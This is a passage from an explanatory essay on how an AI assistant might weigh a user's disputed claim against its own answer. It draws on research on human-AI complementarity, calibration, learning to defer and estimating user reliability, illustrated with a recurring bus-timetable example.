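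The gains depended on the model's probabilities for each image. When the researchers used only the model's top answer on CIFAR-10, the combined error rate was 4.71%, no better than the person's own. Without the probabilities, the formula can't identify the images the model is unsure about, which are the ones where the person's answer should change the result.

Kerrigan and colleagues needed only ten labelled images to produce a team that outperformed both the person and the model. Although a confusion matrix for ten categories has 100 entries, they could use so few images because they started from a default matrix and used the images to adjust it. The default assumes that the person is about as accurate as the model was on its training images and makes every possible mistake equally often. An assistant could start from a similar default with a new user, but it would be assuming that the user's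 errors are evenly spread, and ten cases are far too few to reveal most misconceptions. It would have to learn those from other people's answers.

Another version of the method needs no correct answers, which matters for an assistant because it rarely finds out who was right. This version alternates between estimating the true labels from the current confusion matrix and re-estimating the matrix from those labels. It needed more human answers, but the team still outperformed both of its members.

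All of these tests used images, and Kerrigan and colleagues caution that the gains may not carry over to tasks like answering questions from text. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that the gains can carry over to text. In that study, neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models saw pairs of research abstracts, one real and one with altered results, and had to pick the real one. The models were more accurate than the experts, yet adding a human judgment improved every team of one, two or three models.

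Yáñez and colleagues used a statistical method that was simpler than the formula and accounted for each expert's confidence. When they removed all the confidence ratings, teams with a human were no longer reliably better than teams of models alone. An assistant might therefore treat "I'm certain it's 22:40" as stronger evidence than "22:40, I think", provided that users who sound certain are right more often.

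### What if the assistant is overconfident?

The formula assumes the assistant's probabilities are correct, so errors in them affect the result. Suppose the bus assistant should be 80% sure of A but reports 95%, with 4% for B and 1% for the rest. With the original user, whose mistakes are evenly spread, the formula now gives A a probability of 0.77, and the assistant wrongly contests the claim. The user would have to be about 89% reliable, instead of 64%, for the assistant to defer.

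Kerrigan and colleagues showed this by making versions of a model that gave the same answers with different levels of confidence. As the model became overconfident, the team's error rate approached the model's own, because the person's answers hardly counted. As it became underconfident, the error rate approached the person's. They corrected the model's confidence with temperature scaling, which uses a single number to sharpen or flatten all of the model's probabilities. Ten labelled images were enough to set that number too.

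Chat models need a correction like this. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They showed each model an answer, either as its own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were better calibrated when the same answer appeared in the user's message. A developer could therefore get more usable probabilities by showing the assistant its draft answer as though a user had suggested it.

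### When are two opinions really two?

The formula multiplies the two judgments, which is valid only if they are independent given the truth. That is, once the true answer is known, the model's probabilities no longer help predict what the person will say. The assumption fails if some images are so blurred that they mislead both the person and the model, or if the user and the assistant both got the bus time from the same outdated web page.

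Kerrigan and colleagues doubted that the assumption ever holds exactly, so they measured how much the person's label indicated about the model's label once the true category was known. On their scale, zero means independence. The figure was between 0.03 and 0.04 for CIFAR-10. For the distorted photographs, it rose from 0.12 at the mildest distortion to as much as 0.36 at the strongest. The formula still reduced errors there, so it can tolerate some dependence.

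Dependence does more damage to the probabilities themselves. Suppose the assistant and the user have read the same timetable, and the assistant's 80% for A already reflects everything in it. If the user says A, the formula raises the probability to 97% without any new facts. If the user says B, the formula moves the assistant to B for no good reason. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that if a model already makes perfect use of the facts both parties share, combining it with a person whose answers are at all informative makes its probabilities worse.

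They also found signs of this double counting in experiments. When the person and the model saw the same distorted photographs, the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combination. The best-calibrated model did produce the best combination on a set of skin-lesion images, where a simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the position of the lesion.

An assistant should therefore give a user's claim more weight when the user probably has a different source. For example, a passenger standing at the stop can provide information that the assistant's timetable lacks, which a passenger reading the same timetable mostly can't. Shared errors also limit how much any team of a person and an assistant can gain.

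### A claim and a reason

A confusion matrix covers answers given without reasons, but users often explain themselves. A passenger might say that the notice at the stop gives 22:40, and the assistant has to weigh the claim about the notice separately from the time itself.

Users sometimes give a reason that includes how they know the answer. If people who say they have just read the notice are right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are evenly spread, B rises to 91% in the original example. The 70% figure was an average over all passengers, and the assistant now knows that this passenger belongs to a better-informed group.

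Other reasons are arguments the assistant can check, and their strength doesn't depend on who makes them. If a user disputes the answer to a calculation and shows their working, correct working settles the question even if that user is usually wrong. Faulty working can make the claim weaker evidence than it would be with no explanation. A user who reached B only through an arithmetic slip would have said B whether or not it was true, so the claim is no longer evidence for B, and the assistant should return to its original 80% for A.

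The assistant can also count a good argument twice. This happens if it raises its own probability for B after reading the argument and then applies the formula with the user's 70% reliability, because the argument is the reason the user said B.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight language models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each one with a conflicting answer from another model. About half of the original answers were correct. The models switched to the new answer 24.1% of the time when they saw only the answer, 43.3% when they also saw part of the reasoning behind it, and 56.1% when they saw all of the reasoning.

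Some of that extra switching was justified. When models saw only the answer, they were 15.2 percentage points more likely to switch if their first answer was wrong than if it was right. When they saw the full reasoning, the gap was 21.1 points. But the full reasoning also made them abandon correct answers more often, 45.2% of the time compared with 16.4%.

The wording of a bare claim had an even larger effect. When the challenge was a casual "The answer should be" followed by the new answer, the models switched 84.5% of the time and gave up 75.7% of their correct answers. That challenge offered no more reasoning than the plain answer, which had made them switch 24.1% of the time. Under the formula, the casual wording would deserve more weight only if people who phrase a claim that way are right more often.

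## When do a person and an AI do better together than either alone?

In the image tests by Kerrigan and colleagues, a formula combined the judgments of a person and an AI, and together they made fewer mistakes than either did alone. People who use an AI usually have to combine the judgments themselves, by reading its suggestion and then deciding, and they are much worse at it than the formula.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by how much scores typically vary. On average, people with an AI scored 0.64 higher than people without one, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever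 of the two did better alone.

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, as a user does in chat. The combination beat both the people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One study in the collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

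The losses came from decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (−0.27). Tasks that involved creating something showed a gain of 0.19, but this was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance. Disputing a bus time is closer to a decision task. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse experiments on generative AI, which produced 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people with an AI beat unaided people by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Teams did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks, although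 a comparison across studies can't show that this caused the improvement.

Participants may also have had too little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only 10 with experiments where participants saw the correct answers as they went along. When people saw both explanations and correct answers, the team beat its better member by an estimated 0.30. With explanations alone, it fell short by 0.31. The positive estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and none of the studies varied the feedback experimentally. If the effect is real, chat is at a disadvantage because users often never find out who was right.

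### How much can a team gain?

Even a team that settles every disagreement correctly gains only from cases where one party is right and the other is wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 70% correctly. The possible gain depends on how often they make the same mistakes. The table shows three possibilities for 100 questions.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Strongly shared errors |
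|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 62 | 68 |
| Only the assistant right | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Only the user right | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Score with perfect arbitration | 94 | 88 | 82 |
| Assistant right when they disagree | 63% | 69% | 86% |
| Both right when they agree | 90% | 84% | 79% |

The assistant scores 80 and the user 70 in every column. If their errors are independent, only the user is right on 14 questions, so a perfect arbitrator could add 14 to the assistant's score. If their errors overlap heavily, it could add only 2.

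Shared errors also change how the assistant should treat a disagreement. With independent errors, the odds that the assistant is right are 24 to 14, or about 1.7 to 1. If users sound certain twice as often in disagreements where they are right as in those where they are wrong, a user's certainty tips the odds towards the user. With strongly shared errors, the odds are 6 to 1 in the assistant's favour, and the same certainty only reduces them to 3 to 1. The assistant should then contest the claim, even though the user is right just as often overall as in the case with independent errors.

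Agreement between the user and the assistant is also weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. If their errors are independent, agreement raises the chance that the assistant is right from 80% to 90%. If their errors are strongly correlated, the chance after agreement is 79%, so the user's support adds no evidence that the assistant is right.

### How well must a team settle its disagreements?

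Real teams don't always choose correctly between the person's answer and the AI's. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out how well they need to choose. If the team always goes with the shared answer when the person and the AI agree, its score can differ from the AI's only where the person overrides the AI, so the team beats the AI exactly when those overrides are right more often than wrong. By the same reasoning, it beats the person exactly when the person's switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong, and complementarity requires both conditions.

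For example, always accepting the assistant's answers gives a score of 80. If the user overrides ten of them and is right on six, the score rises to 82. If the user is right on only four, it falls to 78.

This result covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes nothing about how the person or the AI reaches a judgment. Campagner and colleagues compared it with seven sets of medical decisions, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a real or simulated AI's diagnosis, and then made a final one. In three of the seven sets, the teams did better than either member alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and when clinicians overrode it, they were wrong more often than right. The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

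In the four sets where teams did worse than the AI alone, they appear to have fallen short mainly because clinicians ignored good advice. In one of these, a study of knee scans, radiologists who were wrong adopted the AI's correct diagnosis in only 46 of 284 cases. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own diagnosis in 202 of 223 cases. In the other three sets, clinicians accepted correct advice between 34% and 41% of the time when they were wrong. People could also ignore an assistant that contests only false claims.

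### When can no rule for combining help?

A rule for combining judgments is limited by the information it receives. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies rules that use only the two answers and each party's confidence. Such a rule is worth using only if it beats the simpler policy of always backing the more accurate party. In the table, that policy settles 63% of disagreements correctly when the two parties' errors are independent and 86% when their errors are strongly shared.

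In Guo and colleagues' model, the more the two parties' errors overlap, the more often both are close to guessing when they disagree. The two parties' confidence then gives little indication of who is right. Guo and colleagues measure the overlap as a correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and would be 1 if both parties always erred on the same questions, and they derive a threshold above which no confidence-based rule can beat the better party. The table's three columns have correlations of 0, 0.33 and 0.65.

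The derivation assumes yes-or-no questions, well-calibrated confidence and evidence whose strength follows bell curves of equal width. In a test on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image model, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The gain below the threshold was largest, at 5.8 points, when one party was much better than the other at telling its correct answers from its mistakes.

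The general idea is more useful than the formula for the threshold, which holds only when both parties are barely better than chance. For the assistant and user in the table, the formula gives a threshold of 1.53, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper's explanation of the theorem applies a threshold of 0.8 to two parties who are each 80% accurate, which is also too far above chance for the formula to hold. Whether confidence could help when errors are strongly shared therefore depends on how informative the confidence is. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't cover severely overconfident language models.

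### What if the user doesn't know how good the AI is?

A person with a new assistant rarely knows how accurate it is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) modelled someone who makes a numerical forecast, sees an AI's forecast and knows only that the AI's forecast is related to the truth to at least some minimum degree. They asked when this person can use the AI's forecast and be certain of doing no worse on average than without it. This is an easier target than complementarity, because the team only has to do at least as well as the person alone.

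The condition for a guaranteed improvement is

$$\gamma<\delta\,s$$

Here $\gamma$ is the largest plausible covariance between the two parties' errors (how far they move together), $\delta$ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth, and $s$ is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.4, the condition holds when $\gamma$ is below 0.2. For an expert with an $s$ of 0.1, $\gamma$ must be below 0.05, so the AI's errors must overlap less with the expert's for the expert to benefit safely. If the two parties tend to err in opposite directions, $\gamma$ is negative and the condition always holds.

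Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with forecasts from GPT-5 models. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events and trends, the baseline correlation between human and model errors was 0.96. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes both forecasts wrong in the same direction. When humans and models predicted the results of 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.22.

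The researchers tried prompts designed to make the model's errors differ from people's. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task, asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, produced a negative correlation between the two. On ForecastBench, asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation to 0.50, but asking the model to predict and correct human errors raised it to 0.995. Telling an assistant to challenge its users may therefore do little to make its judgments independent of theirs.

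### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also misjudge how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), examines correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share some evidence.

They give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, it is 83%. If the AI has only repeated the doctor's reading of the same evidence, the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the overlap will think it is 83%.

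In the general model, the person and the AI each average several clues, some of which they have in common. The overlap is the fraction of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who knew the overlap could discount the repeated clues, so an AI would never make their decisions worse. Someone who ignores the overlap counts those clues twice, but still benefits from any AI if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, a weak AI makes them less accurate than they would be alone, because the double counting hurts accuracy more than the few new clues improve it.

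The range of AI precision in which a person and an AI do better together than either alone can be narrow. Precision here is one divided by the variance of the errors. Suppose the overlap is two thirds and the person's clues are as informative as the background knowledge that everyone starts with. The AI then helps only if it is at least 0.67 times as precise as the person, and it does better alone once it is more than 1.11 times as precise. With an overlap of 75% or more, no level of AI precision makes the two better together than either alone. The model assumes that the person never learns to correct for the overlap.

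Overlap is likely to be common in chat. Suppose the bus passenger got 22:40 from another AI that had learned from much the same web pages as the assistant. If the assistant agrees, the passenger may think two sources have confirmed the time when there is only one. If the passenger got 22:40 from the same assistant the day before, the assistant may only be repeating its earlier answer. In either case, it could ask where the time came from, or say that its own figure comes from an old timetable.

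If the assistant disagrees with a user who relied on similar sources, the table's "strongly shared" column is the better guide, unless the user's other AI has just looked up the current timetable.

### Can a conversation produce a new answer?

The mathematical results above are about selecting or weighing existing judgments. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude discussion that leads to an answer neither party had at the start. Such discussion could help with the questions in the table that both parties get wrong. For example, the passenger may know about the public holiday while the assistant knows the holiday timetable.

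*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people chatting with GPT-4o did better than either. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 39% alone but raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself.

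The researchers applied the same analysis to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. People with the AI did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. Their gains came almost entirely from following the AI when it was right, and were only 21% to 38% of what perfect arbitration would have achieved.

The two experiments used different tasks and different AI systems, so conversation may not explain the whole difference. A model that fails a question alone may succeed once a user rewords it or adds a hint. That would still be a benefit of talking, but it would not mean the person had solved the problem despite the AI. Both language models are also far weaker than current ones.

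Even so, the results are a reason for an assistant to do more than state a different answer. If the assistant only says "I have 22:10", the passenger has two times to choose between. Asking which day they are travelling could reveal that both are wrong.

### What if the assistant is nearly always right?

In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on a type of factual question, the user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the user is right in 3.5% of cases, and only the assistant is right in 28.5%, so the assistant is right in 89% of disagreements. It should contest most of them, but give way when the user's evidence is strong enough to overcome odds of about eight to one.

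With the stronger assistant, perfect arbitration would raise the score from 95% to 98.5%, compared with a rise from 80% to 94% with the weaker one. No team could beat an assistant that never made a mistake, so complementarity would then be impossible.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the case of a perfect AI to argue that a team can be reliable without complementarity. A person who accepted everything such an AI said would be very reliable. Complementarity also doesn't guarantee reliability, since two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly less badly together than alone.

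Ferrario and colleagues raise four objections to using complementarity as the main standard for human-AI teams. The concept has little theory behind it. Researchers can establish it only after they know the correct answers, so people can't use it to decide whom to trust on the case in front of them. It measures only relative accuracy, and a team with a better average may still treat some groups unfairly. It also leaves out the size of the gain and the effort required, so a tiny improvement that takes hours of checking counts the same as a large one that takes seconds. They would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a particular way of working together is reliable, alongside validation and monitoring.

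When an assistant's user keeps the final decision, it is often better to compare their joint performance with the person alone than with the AI alone, because letting the AI decide isn't an option. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise consider this comparison useful when full automation is ruled out. By that standard, contesting is worthwhile if it makes users right more often, even if they never match the assistant. Comparison with the AI alone can still reveal a problem. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and the people who consult it are right only 80% of the time, either it is failing to object or they are dismissing objections they should accept.

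## How can an assistant judge the reliability of an unknown user?

In the bus example, the assistant should favour 22:40 only if the user's reliability is above 64%. With a stranger, it has to estimate that reliability from whatever it can observe.

### Starting from the average user

A sensible first guess is the average accuracy of people who ask this kind of question, say 60%. The assistant also needs a rule for how far to move from that guess as evidence comes in, and statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this. With a Beta(6,4) prior, the assistant reasons as if it had already seen ten answers from this user, six right and four wrong, and adds each new result to the count.

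At 60%, the assistant should contest the user's time of 22:40. Suppose the user also mentions the route's terminus, operator and fare, all of which the assistant can check. If all three are correct, the user has been right nine times out of 13, or 69%, and the assistant should favour the user's time. If only two are correct, the user has been right eight times out of 13, or 62%, and the assistant should still contest it.

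The size of the imaginary record, ten answers here, depends on how much users differ. All three priors below start at 60%.

| Prior | Three of three correct | Two of three correct |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1.5, 1): users vary widely | 81.8% | 63.6% |
| Beta(6, 4) | 69.2% | 61.5% |
| Beta(60, 40): users are much alike | 61.2% | 60.2% |

Three correct answers suggest that a user is well above average if users vary widely in reliability, but they are mostly luck if nearly everyone is right about 60% of the time.

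The calculation treats every check as equally informative, but some questions are so easy that almost anyone gets them right. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the GLAD model, which accounts for this. It sets the chance of a correct answer at $1/(1+e^{-\alpha\beta})$, where $\alpha$ is the person's ability and $\beta$ is how easy the question is. When $\beta$ is 2, people with abilities of 0.5 and 1 are right 73% and 88% of the time. When $\beta$ is 8, the figures are 98% and almost 100%, so a correct answer does little to distinguish the two people. The question about the terminus may be that easy.

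The assistant can also check a user's claims only against what it already knows, but the user's reliability matters most on things the assistant doesn't know. A passenger who gets the fare wrong may still have correctly read tonight's notice, which the assistant hasn't seen.

### Learning from a few checked answers

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, built L2D-Pop to work with experts who were not in its training data. They suggest that a radiologist covering for a colleague could diagnose a few old cases before the shift. Each case goes into a context set with its correct answer and the radiologist's answer. A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers and averages the lists. The rejector uses this average and the new case to decide whether to defer to the radiologist. The system trains on many experts from the same population, so it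 learns to estimate from a few records how well a person will do on other cases.

A plain average gives every record the same weight, while a second version gives more weight to records that resemble the current case. For a photograph of a car, it relies mostly on how the expert did with cars. Tailor and colleagues tested this by merging 100 image categories into 20 groups of five and simulating experts who reliably knew only three of the five categories in some groups. The weighted version did better than the plain average. When a user makes a claim about buses, an assistant should likewise give more weight to their earlier claims about buses than to those about restaurants.

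In a simpler simulation, three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the classifier could do no better than chance on one cluster of cases. A system trained on the average expert deferred on the same cases regardless of which expert was available. L2D-Pop never deferred to the worst expert, and it deferred to the best one on every case in the difficult cluster.

The main tests used everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with context sets of 50 to 140 cases. Half of the simulated experts in each test were new to the system. L2D-Pop's advantage over the average-expert system shrank as the experts' strengths became more alike. The Beta priors above show the same pattern.

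With no context set, L2D-Pop decided nearly 99% of cases itself instead of deferring to the expert. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe because the system has no information about the expert. An assistant that did the same in conversation would dispute almost every stranger who disagreed with it. Tailor and colleagues also suggest treating an expert without records as average, which is a better starting point for an assistant.

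Fifty checked answers is far more than a short chat provides. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) trained a model on as few as 20 answers per expert and used it to predict how each expert would do on the remaining training cases. As answers were added, the resulting system's accuracy quickly approached that of a system trained on the experts' full records. But each simulated expert on the ten-category tasks was always right on eight categories and always wrong on the other two, so one answer per category is enough to identify all of the expert's weaknesses. Real people's mistakes are less regular, so finding the pattern would take more answers.

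Judging someone on a narrower question also takes less data. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* describes a method that narrows the possible answers to a plausible few, then picks the expert who is best at telling those few apart. The method needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert in tests on two image collections. With this approach, the bus assistant would judge whether the passenger can tell the weekday timetable from the weekend one, rather than how much the passenger knows about buses in general.

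### Keeping a running record

A person's reliability can also change while the system is relying on them. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues' rejector keeps a running summary of earlier cases and receives feedback on whether the expert was right on the last case with a known result. It gets that feedback only for cases it deferred, and only after someone has verified the expert's answer. In one test, simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled photographs. The system did 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points better than one that ignored time. With the three people's real answers, the gains were 0.8 to 3.8 points, although the smallest could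 have been due to chance.

Surprisingly little of this came from the running record. Withholding all feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned when in a session each person tended to get worse. Feedback helped more when someone departed from the usual pattern, improving performance by 0.58 points when one simulated expert's accuracy temporarily fell by a further 15 points. An assistant might similarly gain more from knowing that people's memory of bus times goes out of date when the timetable changes than from scoring one user's last few claims.

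Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers can't detect when an expert has become reliable again. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* avoids this problem by occasionally choosing at random among its own possible answers and the available experts. After each case, it requires feedback only on whether the answer it chose was correct and what consulting the expert cost.

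Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm's total loss over $T$ cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule in hindsight by an amount that grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. The bound on the average excess loss per case therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. This guarantee could be useful to a hospital with thousands of scans, but it is little use in a conversation with five checkable claims.

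Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that can send questions to a queue of human experts. The system learns the true answer only for questions it deferred, and only once they reach the front of the queue. An early overestimate of the model's accuracy could last indefinitely, because the system would keep answering and never get the feedback that would correct the estimate. To prevent this, their algorithm uses an estimate near the low end of what the evidence allows, so it defers more at first and gets the feedback it needs. However, the paper assumes that the experts are always right, so the system learns how reliable the model is but not how reliable the experts are.

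If a chat assistant contests the user's answer of 22:40, the user may check the notice, and the result would be one of the few verified answers the assistant is likely to get. Objecting just to collect data would be annoying, but asking what date is on the notice is a small request.

### What if nobody knows the right answers?

People's accuracy can sometimes be estimated purely from how often they agree. The classic method is by Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains the underlying model, in which each question has a hidden true answer, each person has a confusion matrix, and people's answers are independent given the true answer.

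The usual way to fit this model is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. Write $\pi_k$ for how common answer $k$ is, $z_{im}$ for person $m$'s answer to question $i$, and $\theta_m(j\mid k)$ for how often that person says $j$ when the truth is $k$. The first step estimates the truth from everyone's answers:

$$P(y_i=k)\;\propto\;\pi_k\prod_m \theta_m(z_{im}\mid k)$$

The second step re-estimates $\pi$ and each person's matrix as if those probabilities were correct. The process typically starts from a majority vote, so people who often side with the majority gain influence. This changes the estimated truth, which changes everyone's influence again, and the steps repeat until the estimates stabilize. Gao and Zhou (2013) proved in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that a version of this procedure converges on the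 right answers at a known rate.

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three passengers answer many yes-or-no questions, make mistakes independently and are equally accurate whether the truth is yes or no. If passenger 1 has accuracy $p_1$, write $b_1=2p_1-1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two passengers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

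$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=\frac{1+b_1b_2}{2}$$

If passengers 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, then $b_1b_2$ is 0.48. If 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time and 2 and 3 agree 62%, the other products are 0.32 and 0.24. Then $b_1^2$ is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so $b_1$ is 0.8 and passenger 1 is right 90% of the time. Passengers 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time. We have to assume that the passengers do better than guessing, because three people who were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree just as often.

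A conversation has only two parties, the user and the assistant, and their rate of agreement depends on the accuracy of both. Frequent disagreement could therefore be either one's fault. If the assistant already knows its own accuracy, it can estimate the user's from how often they agree. For example, if the assistant is right 80% of the time and agrees with the user on 62% of questions, the user is right 70% of the time. But the standard error of that estimate is about 26 percentage points after ten questions, and still about eight after 100.

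Shared mistakes also distort the estimate. If an 80% accurate assistant and a 70% accurate user get some of their information from the same pages, they might agree on 74% of questions, and the same calculation would put the user's accuracy at 90%.

Reliability is harder to judge in a chat because most claims come from a single user. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) points out that when each question has been answered by only one person, expectation-maximisation rates everyone as perfect, because it compares each answer only with itself. The paper instead trains a model on the answers and uses its predictions in place of the truth. This separates people who always answer correctly from those who guess, as long as each has answered enough questions. An assistant that did this would score users by how often they agreed with it, so a passenger who correctly reported a new timetable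 that the assistant didn't know about would get a lower score.

A company that runs an assistant could compare answers across many conversations, since hundreds of passengers may name a time for the same bus, but few users will have answered the same questions. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), directly estimating the full pattern of answers from $M$ people choosing among $K$ options takes on the order of $K^M$ questions that all of them have answered. For five users and four possible times, that is about 1,000 questions. Methods that compare people in pairs need less overlap. Pooled answers are probably more useful for setting the average reliability an assistant starts from than for judging any one user.

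### Can an assistant tell from the conversation?

The remaining evidence is what users write and how they write it. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) asked GPT-4o five times how expert the person behind each question was. With a simple prompt, the consistency of its answers scored 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It answered "unknown" 28% and 83% of the time, respectively. Some other methods looked more consistent mainly because they nearly always gave "unknown" as the answer. That was arguably the right response, because the questions came from exam-style tests and revealed little about whoever was asking. Cao and Huang also note that anyone can paste a question full of jargon from the web.

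Asking the user worked much better. Cao and Huang built a system that asks an average of 1.2 probing questions before rating the user's expertise on a five-level scale. It was 56% to 87% accurate, while methods that didn't ask were about 20% accurate, no better than guessing. These figures are probably optimistic because the simulated users had fixed gaps in their knowledge, and the human volunteers were acting out an assigned level of expertise, using a list of what someone at that level would know.

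*Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran et al., 2025) analyzed 25,033 real English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4-Turbo rated each user's expertise from the user's messages and Copilot's from its replies. It also judged, from the replies alone, what level of expertise Copilot seemed to assume the user had. By these ratings, users had less expertise than Copilot in 80.1% of conversations. Copilot overestimated the user's expertise in 57.4% and underestimated it in 4.23%.

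One model assigned all of these labels from half of each conversation. Three of the researchers each labelled 50 conversations by hand and agreed with the model at least 70% of the time, but on a three-level scale, because they found five levels too hard to tell apart. GPT-4-Turbo's instructions also associated novices with vague or general questions. People mostly ask about what they don't know, so a method like this will tend to rate them low. Palta and colleagues left out subjects such as travel, where they thought expertise hardly applied, and a passenger with no expertise in transport can still be right about the notice in front of them.

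Users' descriptions of themselves are not much more helpful. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2026) asked people to rate their knowledge of a product such as laptops or bicycles, tested them on 30 factual statements, and then had them find a hidden product by chatting with an AI. Self-ratings were only weakly related to test scores. Self-described novices found the product 44.4% of the time and self-described experts 36.4%. The top fifth by test score found it 40.4% of the time and the bottom fifth 35.9%. With 515 conversations in total, both gaps could be due to chance, but the weak link between self-ratings and test scores is reason enough not to treat confidence as knowledge.

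The wording of the 515 conversations gave only faint clues. People in the top fifth wrote 17.3 words per message, compared with 14.0 in the bottom fifth, and mentioned 9.0 specific product features per conversation, versus 6.8. Language models that used the transcripts to sort users into three levels were right 21% to 49% of the time, and models trained for the task reached 52%. The middle level covered everyone between the bottom and top fifths, so always answering "intermediate" would probably have done about as well.

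Park, Tark and Gong (2026) added typing rhythm in *ExPerT*. They recorded 40 students typing 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and found that people typed technical terms faster and more evenly when they rated their own expertise higher. A language model given the text, the typing data and ten earlier examples from the same student predicted these ratings with an average error of 0.40 on a five-point scale. The error was 0.49 with the text alone and 1.16 with the best earlier method. That earlier method is a weak baseline, since students rated themselves novices on about half the questions and always guessing "novice" would have given an error of 0.95.

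The system did worse when its examples came from people other than the user, as they would for a new user. It also predicts how expert people feel they are, which *RecQuest* suggests is a poor guide to what they know.

### What is an unverifiable credential worth?

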